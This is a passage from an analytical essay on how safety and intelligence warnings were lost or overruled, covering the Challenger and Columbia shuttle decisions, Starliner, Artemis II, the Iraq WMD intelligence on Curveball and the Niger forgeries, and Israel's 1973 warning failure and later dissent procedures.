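Aldrich's response to a doubt about ice is a better guide to how he might have handled the doubts about the O-rings. At nine that morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told him directly that ice on the launch pad was an unknown and that it could not assure him it was safe to fly. Aldrich asked NASA's engineers, who thought the ice would do no harm, and he went ahead with the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, and ice did not cause the accident. But if Aldrich had heard about the O-rings, he could easily have asked Marshall and accepted its answer in the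 same way.

What Aldrich learned would have depended on when he was told. Early in the evening, he would have heard that a contractor might refuse to fly, and by nine, that it plainly refused to fly below a stated temperature. By midnight, the contractor had studied the concern and withdrawn it. Lovingood's advice to call Aldrich was therefore much more valuable at half past six than it would have been six hours later.

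### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003, about 80 seconds after the launch of the shuttle *Columbia*, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed it on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three separate requests:

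- On 17 January Bob Page, who led the review of the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston.
- The same day Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, e-mailed his engineering superiors, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

Rocha co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers working out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. All of them supported the request.

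Austin and Hale each contacted the military outside the official channel. Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight. When she heard about this on 22 January, she asked several of them whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. NASA cancelled the request at 8:30 am, within 90 minutes of making it. Ham said later that she had not known the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures, but she never asked the team.

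The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of Rocha's request, although it was partly a response to Hale's. A contractor manager had told Rocha's co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad to get the pictures they needed to assess it, which put them in much the same position as Lund in 1986.

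Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminding his managers that NASA used posters to tell staff to speak up about safety. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

There were other ways to request the pictures of *Columbia*, but each depended on the shuttle managers, who had already refused. The next day Barbara Conte, from mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own part of the organisation. Rocha declined because the shuttle managers would still have to agree. Conte and a colleague raised it anyway with the flight director, Leroy Cain, who checked, learned that the shuttle programme had said no, and wrote, "I consider it to be a dead issue." A headquarters manager had also alerted Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, who deferred to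 the shuttle managers.

### How the foam analysis shrank

The team's main tool was Crater, an equation that estimates how deep debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had tested it on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece of foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile itself. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage from small debris and did not account for the tile's tougher lower layer. For the carbon panels along the front of the wing, the team used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that ice would go through a panel at angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees, but foam is lighter than ice, so the engineers judged that the panel would hold.

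On 24 January these results went up the chain in under two hours:

1. At 7:00 am the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, before a crowd that filled the room and lined the corridor. They presented five damage scenarios, with a sixth unfinished, and stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that Crater was far outside its tested range. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight.
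2. At 8:00 McCormack summarised this aloud to the Mission Management Team, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but did not mention Crater's limits.
3. Ham restated it as no burn-through and therefore no catastrophic damage, only tiles to replace after landing. Nobody asked a technical question. Some people listening by telephone could not hear part of the discussion.
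4. The log entry at 8:59 recorded that there appeared to be no safety issue.
5. The official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam at all.

Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers' recommendation, but in Columbia's case the managers accepted the engineers' own mistaken conclusion without the reasons for distrusting it. On 27 January an engineering manager asked Rocha and others whether they agreed that the flight was safe. They all said yes, though most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures, which he had not asked about.

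One correction did reach Ham. Rocha noticed that she probably believed the analysis was complete, and said so in an e-mail on 26 January. McCormack corrected Ham the next day. By then the last scenario was finished and had the same result, so the correction changed nothing.

Even without pictures, the information available during the mission was adequate to determine the foam's effect on both tiles and panels, according to the Board's findings, which Spaceflight Now reprints. Ham doubted that anyone could do anything about serious damage. *Columbia* broke up during its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. NASA later studied for the Board whether the crew could have been saved, and concluded that a rescue by another shuttle, *Atlantis*, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had acted early.

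### Accepted deviance or schedule pressure

One explanation of both accidents is that managers were in a hurry. Before *Columbia* flew, NASA's leaders had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for a section of the International Space Station, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. If the foam was dangerous, NASA's rules required managers to solve the problem before the next shuttle flight. That flight was due in about a month, and Ham was to help manage its launch.

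The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident (Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* introduces the book). One part of it is the *normalization of deviance*, in which engineers see something the design does not allow for, such as a scorched O-ring, and treat the shuttle's safe return as evidence that the flaw is tolerable. The next, slightly worse case then looks familiar. The other part is *structural secrecy*, in which specialised work, reporting rules and layers of management keep facts from senior people without anyone intending to hide them. Vaughan concluded that the Marshall managers had mostly followed the rules. She did not deny the pressure, but thought it had become so ordinary that people hardly noticed it.

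The acceptance of deviance explains well why the files contained no warnings. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the anomaly reports sent to Aldrich. The shuttle's requirements allowed no debris to hit it, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) records that foam came off the same part of the tank on 10 percent of the flights with usable pictures. The Board applied Vaughan's phrase, "normalization of deviance", to both accidents.

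Mulloy's late call to Aldrich is good evidence for structural secrecy. A manager who cared only about launching on time would have kept quiet about the recovery ships too. But the launch rules required him to discuss the weather in the recovery area, and they contained nothing about the temperature of the joints. He reported what the rules made him report. (A cynic could answer that the ships were unlikely to stop the launch, so he could afford to mention them.)

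Neither idea explains the caucus very well. Lund refused to accept the deviance at nine o'clock but had accepted it by eleven. Mason said that the managers had meanwhile considered tests in which badly cut rings still sealed. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much effect on him, but the Commission's explanation fits the speed of the reversal better. On that account, the managers were under pressure, but more from a customer than from the schedule.

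Ham's e-mails also fit pressure better than the idea that she had grown used to foam loss. On 21 January she wrote that the reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier foam loss were "lousy then" and still were. She had seen that the argument was weak, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that by then she was more concerned about what the foam strike meant for the next flight than about the damage to this one.

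Schedule pressure explains why managers preferred the reassuring answer, but Vaughan's account better explains why the people above them heard so little. A more relaxed schedule would therefore have been at most a partial remedy. It might have made Thiokol's managers braver, but it would not have brought the O-ring problem to Aldrich's attention.

### A separate authority and a right to dissent

In its chapter on NASA's organisation, the Board called the shuttle managers' decisions "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic in nature". It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters rather than by the programme it checked. The authority would control the technical requirements, rule on every waiver and decide what counted as an anomaly. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and his project could not have left O-ring erosion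 out of the anomaly reports. NASA adopted a version of this, with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and crew health.

NASA also wrote a dissent procedure into its programme management rules. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take them to the next level up. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level to the Administrator, who heads the agency.

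This procedure would have helped McDonald, who objected and got a vague promise that somebody would pass his objection on. It would also have given Rocha permission to do what he thought improper. It may not have helped Boisjoly, who kept silent when Reinartz asked for comments because he believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers. The procedure also sensibly asks dissenters for a sound rationale, but an engineer whose complaint is that nobody has the data may struggle to supply one, as Lund and Rocha did.

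### Starliner, 2024 to 2026

On 5 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took off on its first flight with a crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. They planned to spend eight to fourteen days in space. Thrusters failed as the capsule approached the Space Station, and for weeks NASA and Boeing argued over whether it could safely bring the two astronauts home. Boeing believed it could, but on 24 August NASA decided to send the capsule back empty.

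Steve Stich, the NASA manager in charge of the programme, said there was too much uncertainty about how the thrusters would behave. As a flight director in 2003, he had written to *Columbia*'s crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". In 2024 NASA put the burden of proof back on those who wanted to fly, where Lund had expected it to be. The capsule landed safely, but that does not show that the doubters were wrong, just as earlier safe landings had not shown that the O-rings were sound.

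This was a fairly easy test of the remedy, however, because the astronauts were safe on the station and another company's capsule could fetch them. Caution was expensive and embarrassing but led to no deaths. The decision to launch them was harder, and NASA handled it worse. An investigation team finished its report in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, and NASA published it on 19 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reported that the team found hardware failures, gaps in how NASA and Boeing had qualified the hardware, and cultural problems. In the NASA announcement, the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, acknowledged that Starliner had also had trouble on its uncrewed flights. NASA still put people on board, which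 looks a lot like accepted deviance.

NASA has classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which it also uses for *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) notes that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) adds that they described communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission.

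The doubters got the outcome that mattered most to Wilmore and Williams, who came home in the other capsule after about nine months. But judging by the investigators' description, the two sides do not seem to have followed an orderly procedure for writing down the facts they agreed on. People who have been through a bitter argument may hesitate to start another, even if they won.

### The Artemis II heat shield

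The dispute over Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight around the Moon since the Apollo programme, is a harder test because the objector lost. On an uncrewed flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield shed charred material in a way engineers had not predicted. NASA announced in December 2024 that gas trapped inside the material had cracked it. The agency kept the same kind of shield for Artemis II and changed the capsule's path back through the atmosphere to reduce stress on the shield.

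Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after *Columbia*, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to rely on this. In January 2026 Isaacman invited him and other outside experts to question the engineers and see their data. Camarda remained unconvinced, and NASA kept to its plan.

Unlike Boisjoly and Rocha, he was able to put his objections to the head of the agency before the flight. But he had already left NASA, and he got there through public criticism and Isaacman's invitation, so his case is little evidence of whether a serving engineer with the same doubt could have reached the Administrator through the formal procedure. One flight also can't settle who was right about the shield, since the shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch.

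## Iraq, 2002–2003: a discredited source that stayed in the file

In May 2002 the US Defense Department issued an official notice that an Iraqi source had invented his information. This was firmer than the doubts of NASA's dissenting engineers, which they could not prove. Yet nobody had told Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, about the notice when he repeated the man's claim to the United Nations Security Council nine months later as part of the case against Iraq.

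The most detailed account of how this happened is *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's report. President George W. Bush set up the Commission to find out why American intelligence had been so wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies jointly judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of paper, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no biological stockpile, no substantial chemical one and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme.

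### A notice without a recall

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile organisation that had long urged the overthrow of Saddam Hussein, introduced the source to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) through its Washington representatives. The DIA's human-intelligence service, Defense HUMINT, questioned him in February 2002. He claimed that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile biological weapons laboratories to evade inspectors. Shortly afterwards, a foreign intelligence service and the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs the agency's spies, judged him a fabricator. Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice in May on their recommendation, and senior policymakers heard that he was unreliable.

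His claim was in use again by July. On 13 July the CIA told senior officials that Iraq had transportable production facilities "according to defectors", and he was one of the three defectors it meant. His information also went into the October Estimate and the President's Daily Brief, the set of short intelligence articles the president receives each morning. Powell cited him in his speech of 5 February 2003 as an Iraqi major who had defected.

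Defense HUMINT had sent out the notice but did not recall the original report, reissue it with a warning or attach the notice to it electronically. An analyst looking for material on mobile laboratories would therefore find the report with nothing on it to show that its source was a liar, much as an AI system may find an unmarked copy of a retracted scientific paper. To avoid the mistake, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same source, which was not always obvious from the report itself.

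A division chief from Defense HUMINT who knew about the notice attended the meetings of 2 and 3 February at which officials checked Powell's draft. He raised no objection because, he said later, he did not realise that the passage came from the INC source. The Commission blames his service for not reviewing the material beforehand, which seems fair. But he had received, understood and remembered the notice, and still did not connect it to the passage in the draft.

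A proper recall might not have been enough either. The Estimate attributed the man's claim to an article in *Vanity Fair*, which had quoted him in May 2002 as an unnamed defector. An intelligence service can mark only its own reports, so somebody would still have had to ask who the defector in the article was. *Case Study* mentions this attribution only in an endnote and otherwise treats the missing recall as the cause.

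### How Curveball lost his caveat

The INC source supplied one report, and the CIA later concluded that sources connected with the INC had a "negligible" effect on its overall assessments. Powell cited four human sources for the mobile laboratories, but one of them supplied nearly all the reporting.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | Powell's description | What became of the reporting |
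|---|---|---|---|
| "Curveball" | Almost 100 | A chemical engineer present when the laboratories were running | The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled it in 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | A civil engineer in a position to know the details | He contradicted it in October 2003, but nobody recalled it |
| INC source | 1 | A major who had defected | Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 but no recall |
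| A fourth source | 1 | A source in a position to know | The CIA discovered that he had not been its direct source |

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi questioned by a foreign intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005) identifies as Germany's. The Germans gave the results to Defense HUMINT but would not let the Americans interview him. Defense HUMINT distributed the reports without trying to vet him, because its officials regarded their service as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether a source was credible. The CIA's weapons analysts could judge only whether the laboratories he described were technically possible and fitted what they already knew, and they concluded that the laboratories met both tests.

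In December 2000 the agencies still attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to "credible reporting from a single source" and warned that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three such agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told Senate committees that "we know" Iraq could make them in mobile units. The October 2002 Estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and credited the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Defense HUMINT had distributed the last of Curveball's reports in September 2001, so no new reporting from him can explain the confidence of autumn 2002. The Estimate also called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have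 taken it to mean that the agencies trusted him.

Meanwhile, reasons to doubt Curveball were accumulating. A Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him in May 2000 and noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that it believed much of his reporting but considered some of his behaviour typical of fabricators.

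Satellite pictures also showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took at one site. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They had some reason to suspect this, because there were signs that the Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of the wall in 1998. But UN inspectors visited the site on 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech and more than a month before the invasion, and found that the wall was permanent. When the CIA asked Curveball about the discrepancy a year later, he could not or would not explain it.

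### From a lunch to the night before the speech

In late September or early October 2002 the chief of the CIA division that dealt with the German service had lunch with a representative of that service and asked for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the German answered that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and added that his service would deny this in public. The division chief says he told his own staff, the weapons analysts and the office of James Pavitt, who headed the Directorate of Operations. The division chief thought the news was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other good sources on biological weapons. The analysts knew how much depended on Curveball but trusted him.

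The two sides met on 19 December. An assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, had called the meeting to settle what the CIA thought of Curveball. The division chief's subordinate, known in the record as the group chief, argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. A biological weapons analyst, whom the assistant regarded as the "master" of the case, defended him just as vigorously. In a draft summary the next day, the assistant gave five reasons to believe Curveball and noted near the end that the Germans "may now be downgrading" their opinion of him. When the analyst read this, she asked why the Directorate of Operations had not shared the new evaluation with her side.

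According to the group chief, she and the division chief then went to Pavitt, who told her she was not qualified to judge the source and that analysts should decide. Pavitt does not recall the meeting, though he says he would have agreed that it was the analysts' decision. He also says he did not know in December how central Curveball was.

In late January the draft of Powell's speech reached the division. Its chief says that he struck out the Curveball material, telephoned McLaughlin's assistant, and that afternoon warned McLaughlin in person that the source could be a fabricator. He remembers McLaughlin replying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." On 27 January the CIA's station in the country that handled Curveball wrote that nobody had been able to verify his information. On 3 February the division e-mailed the assistant that the foreign service "cannot vouch for the validity of the information".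 The assistant also wrote to the division that day, on McLaughlin's behalf. He asked about the risk of unwelcome publicity, including where Curveball was and what the reaction might be in the days after the speech, but did not ask whether the story was true.

The division chief says he tried once more to warn about Curveball on the night of 4 February, when Tenet called him for the phone number of another intelligence service. He recalls telling Tenet that the reporting from Curveball's handlers had problems, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. The division chief was surprised to hear Curveball's information in the speech the next day.

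### What McLaughlin and Tenet remember

Tenet agrees that he made the call, but says it was earlier in the evening and that nobody mentioned Curveball. He says he learned of concerns about Curveball only well after the main fighting. McLaughlin does not remember the January warning and says he would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. He remembers the analysts assuring him that the material was sound.

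McLaughlin's best argument is to ask why, if a foreign officer suggested in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball was a fabricator, nobody wrote a formal notice and withdrew the reports, perhaps even before the Estimate came out. He also says nobody objected in the spring of 2003, when the CIA was asking Curveball for his opinion on photographs of captured trailers.

Officers put some of their doubts in writing, but in milder terms than they remember using aloud. In an e-mail to several senior operations officers before the December meeting, the group chief wrote that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit". The Commission's quotations from that e-mail and the one of 3 February do not include the word "fabricator". The Commission concluded that the criticism became less pointed in writing and as it rose through the CIA. The MUM effect, the reluctance to pass on bad news, may partly explain this.

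The division chief's account of warning McLaughlin has some support. The group chief remembers hearing about the conversation shortly afterwards, and Pavitt remembers the division chief telling him about it. McLaughlin's calendar shows a meeting with the division chief on 28 January, but McLaughlin and a document from the time indicate that it was about something else. The two men's accounts of Tenet's call conflict, and neither is corroborated. The Commission was confident that doubts reached McLaughlin in some form, though perhaps without the details. It found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed them to Powell. If McLaughlin had been required to acknowledge the warning in writing, nobody would have needed to reconstruct it from memory two years later.

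His question about the formal notice is still a good one, but a notice would have been harder to arrange than he implies. The reports came from Defense HUMINT, so the CIA would presumably have had to persuade that service to withdraw them, as it had with the notice on the INC source. On 11 February 2003 CIA officers wrote to Defense HUMINT that nobody had vetted Curveball. The division chief there was "shocked" at the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. A subordinate replied that the CIA was "up to their old tricks", and accidentally sent the reply to the CIA as well.

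The retraction of Curveball's reporting did not come until May 2004. Analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded by the end of October 2003 that the reporting was "all false", and in January 2004 travel records confirmed that he had been abroad when he claimed to be working on the laboratories. The Los Angeles Times reported that one analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball had lied was "read the riot ..." and eventually had to leave the office. Some of the delay had a more respectable reason, which was that managers wanted to question Curveball and finish the search in Iraq first, in case they had to revise the retraction.

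### The uranium claim

Powell did leave one doubtful claim out of his speech, about an alleged deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports on the alleged deal, one of which supposedly contained the exact text of an agreement for 500 tons. After Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known if one existed. He also said that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the matter drop.

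On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the alleged uranium sale. That month the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research warned the other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. CIA officers who received the documents did not pass them to the agency's nuclear analysts, who obtained copies only months later. In January 2003 the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence there was of a nuclear programme besides aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The analysts cited attempts to buy uranium in Africa and did not mention the State Department's doubts.

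The uranium claim was cut from one of Bush's speeches in October 2002, but it appeared in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, where he credited it to the British government. When a claim is cut from a speech, the reports behind it stay on file with no warning attached, and the next person who needs an example can find them. The agencies had no formal procedure for vetting the address, and nobody in them asked for the line to be removed.

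Eight days later Powell left the claim out of his own speech because he had learned of the doubts during the vetting at the CIA. He knew of no such problem with Curveball or the INC source.

The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as crude forgeries as soon as it examined them. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. By 11 March the CIA agreed, but it did not act on the original reports until the beginning of April, when the invasion was under way. It then recalled two of them and reissued the third with a warning, because that one also contained information that was not in the forgeries. Defense HUMINT had failed to recall or reissue its reports from the INC source.

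Even so, the DIA stood by the claim for a while. It told the office of the Secretary of Defense that other evidence remained, in Wilson's report and in a report of uranium bound for Iraq in a warehouse in Benin. A Defense HUMINT officer had visited the warehouse about a month after that second report and seen what appeared to be bales of cotton, but his service did not report this until 10 February 2003, after the State of the Union address.

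### Where the dissents stood in the Estimate

The uranium claim was on page 25 of the Estimate, not among the Key Judgments at the front. Aluminium tubes were the main evidence for a nuclear programme. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while the State Department's bureau and the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets. Their dissents were on pages 81 to 85 of the 90-page document, with State's on pages 84 and 85. The Commission observed that the length of such papers encourages policymakers to rely on the Key Judgments.

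The dissents appeared in the separate summary for the president as well as at the back. The summary recorded the disagreement over the tubes and State's view that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". State was the only agency to reject the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. A president who read the summary could see that somebody disagreed, but could not easily judge how much weight to give the disagreement. The phrase "most agencies" gave each agency equal weight, although Energy was the government's main centre of nuclear expertise. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons.

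The count was also misleading about Energy, which rejected the majority's main evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, relying on other purchases, activity at suspect sites and the uranium reports. One of its analysts later admitted that, before the war, the department had not wanted to say that Iraq was not rebuilding the programme. He denied any political pressure, and the Commission found no evidence of such pressure on the agencies' assessments. His admission still suggests that the approaching war affected what the department was willing to say.

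### Repairs by March 2005

By the time the Commission reported, officials had started to change the procedures:

- Defense HUMINT had taken steps to reissue a fabricator's reports with the notice electronically attached.
- The CIA's director was working on procedures to link reports, notices and corrections across all the agencies.
- The Directorate of Operations had introduced fuller descriptions of its sources in September 2004.
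- An agency whose sources appeared in an Estimate now had to verify their reliability, and the CIA's and DIA's collectors would take part from the initial stages.
- Congress had required formal mechanisms for alternative analysis, so that somebody would argue against the prevailing view.

The agencies were slower to correct old errors. In March 2005 the DIA had still not recalled the reports of a second INC source, who had described a possible new nuclear facility. The CIA believed the INC had directed this source. The CIA had also drafted a reassessment of the tubes in the summer of 2004 but had not published it. The Commission was unsure whether the agencies could overcome the technical difficulties of linking reports to corrections.

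The largest gap, later in the process, was that no system recorded which sources had gone into which finished papers and briefings. An agency could withdraw a bad report, but it could not find everything analysts had based on it, so it could not complete a recall. Even a perfect record of citations would have missed some of Curveball's influence. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little left, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them the other way. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

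### Would better routing have stopped the war?

On the evidence in *Case Study*, sending the CIA's biological weapons analysts the same doubts more efficiently would probably have achieved little. They had heard about the hangover, the missing source and the wall before the Estimate, and had explained them away. The Commission argues that the failure on biological weapons came mainly from the agencies' strong assumptions about Iraq, and only secondarily from managers who ignored warnings. Removing Curveball would have left little of the biological case, but the nuclear case depended mainly on the tubes and the chemical case largely on satellite pictures.

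The dates also suggest that the decision did not depend on the Estimate. The White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, before the classified Estimate existed. Analysts wrote the Estimate in response to a senator's request in September, and they told the Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because they expected American troops to face Iraq's weapons soon. This does not prove that Bush had already decided on war, since a government can prepare for a war it has not yet decided to fight.

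The objection is weaker for Powell's speech. He and his staff spent days trying to remove unreliable material, and he had already dropped the uranium claim because of doubts less formal than a fabrication notice. He would very likely have dropped the INC source too if he had known of the notice, and probably Curveball if he had known what the division chief says he was told at lunch. The Security Council would then have heard a weaker case six weeks before the invasion.

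## Israel, 1973 and 2023: an office for dissent and its test

After American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, Congress required them to have somebody argue against the prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence had kept an office for that purpose since the 1970s. It set up the office because of the 1973 war. Five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria had thought war was certain or highly likely, but its director had not.

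Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur. Reservists made up three quarters of the Israeli army and needed about a day to mobilise. Their commanders learned of the attack nine and a half hours before it began, from a warning that gave the wrong start time.

### A lieutenant's memoranda

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov tracked the positions of Egyptian units for the intelligence section of Southern Command, which faced Egypt across the Suez Canal. On 1 October, as a large Egyptian exercise began, he wrote a memorandum arguing that the movements might be preparations for war. On 3 October he wrote a second, listing signs that the exercise was camouflage. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, forwarded neither, because they contradicted the assessment from headquarters, and he left their argument out of the command's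 own reports. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, learned of the memoranda only during the inquiry the following spring.

By then, headquarters could explain almost anything Siman-Tov might have reported as part of the exercise. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph reconstructed its reasoning in a 1998 study for military intelligence, published as *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure* (2023). On 30 September the research department wrote that troop movements, call-ups of reservists and other preparations "in the coming days" would be connected only with the exercise. So when Egypt moved 1,500 tons of live ammunition towards the front, the analysts suggested that its supply troops were practising. They never addressed the low volume of radio traffic in writing, though earlier exercises had produced much more.

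On the morning of 5 October the department issued a long review of activity in both countries. As Bar-Joseph points out, it contained nearly every sign the analysts had defined in advance as a warning of war. In paragraph 40 the department conceded that the deployment along the canal could indicate an attack, but still judged one improbable. A busy general would naturally have turned to the conclusion.

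### Doubts that stopped at the director

Gedaliah kept one lieutenant's view from headquarters, but several higher-ranking officers there had reached the same view on their own. Albert Sudai, who ran the political section of the Egyptian branch, spent a week telling every meeting he could that war was close. Bar-Joseph's *Between Two Failures*, a later article comparing 1973 with 2023, argues that officers were mostly free to disagree inside the department. The problem was that Zeira then told the cabinet flatly that there would be no war, without mentioning the disagreement. But in testimony reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units*, Zeira's nephew, Yosef Zeira, described intimidation of dissenters and said he had to leave a meeting because he would not retract an opposing view.

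Brigadier General Yoel Ben-Porat commanded the unit that intercepted communications. According to Cohen (2014), he told Zeira that he accepted the research department's judgment but felt responsible for giving warning, and asked for 100 to 150 reservists in case the judgment was wrong. The extra listeners could have shown whether the exercise was real. Zeira refused and told him that intelligence had to "protect the nerves of the country".

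Israel had also planted special listening devices in Egypt, which Zeira regarded as a safeguard against a mistaken assessment. Ginsburg, in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, reports that the chief analyst asked Zeira several times a day to switch them on, but he did not. The Chief of Staff and the ministers knew what the devices were for, and they were reassured because Zeira let them believe that the devices were working and had picked up nothing. On the afternoon of 5 October, Ben-Porat's unit decoded a telegram explaining that Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria because both countries had told Moscow they were going to war, but Zeira held up the telegram too.

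He had some reason to be sceptical. Good sources had warned of an attack in May 1973, but none came, because Syria had asked Egypt to wait. On the night of 30 September, the head of the Syrian branch passed on a report, on his own initiative, that war might begin the next day. Northern Command went on alert, nothing happened, and the branch head's superior reprimanded him.

### What the Agranat Commission concluded

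The Agranat Commission (1974), chaired by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, put the main blame on Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev. It found that they had clung to "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not attack until its air force could strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The first part had been out of date for almost a year, because President Anwar Sadat had decided in October 1972 to fight without waiting for more weapons. An Egyptian source reported the decision to Israel within days.

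The Commission also found no basis for Zeira's promise that he would always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The army had relied on the promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves. Only one organisation assessed intelligence for the whole government, so nobody could offer ministers a competing view.

The Commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and the Chief of Staff, David Elazar, from their posts, and taking Gedaliah off intelligence work. It spared the ministers, and CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010) recounts that public anger at this helped force out the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan.

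It looked less closely at how the analysts had argued among themselves. By Bar-Joseph's count, only five officers from the research department testified, and about four pages out of thousands dealt with the department's internal workings. Zeira's successor chose not to investigate further, partly to restore morale. Military intelligence therefore designed its remedies without a detailed study of the problems they were meant to fix.

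### The review office, the memo and the extra agencies

*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes how the new arrangements worked. Kuperwasser had headed the research division until the previous year, so he was writing about a system he had managed.

The review office, or devil's advocate office, criticises the division's assessments and writes papers arguing the opposite case. It also writes about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Its officers are experienced, and Kuperwasser says the analysts respect them. Their papers go straight to the director's office and to all the major decision-makers, so in 1973 they would have reached those decision-makers without relying on Zeira to pass them on.

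An analyst can write a "different opinion" memo disputing their department's conclusions. Bar-Joseph describes a similar postwar rule that let any intelligence officer take a dissenting strategic assessment directly to the head of the corps. This would have let Siman-Tov bypass Gedaliah, but only to reach Zeira. The US State Department's Dissent Channel rests on a similar idea, while NASA's dissent procedure goes further by giving the dissenter a series of appeals. Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticise people who write the memos, but he admits that analysts rarely do so. He suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their opinions. Analysts may also be reluctant because writing the year's only dissent would make them conspicuous, even if their superiors promise not to criticise them.

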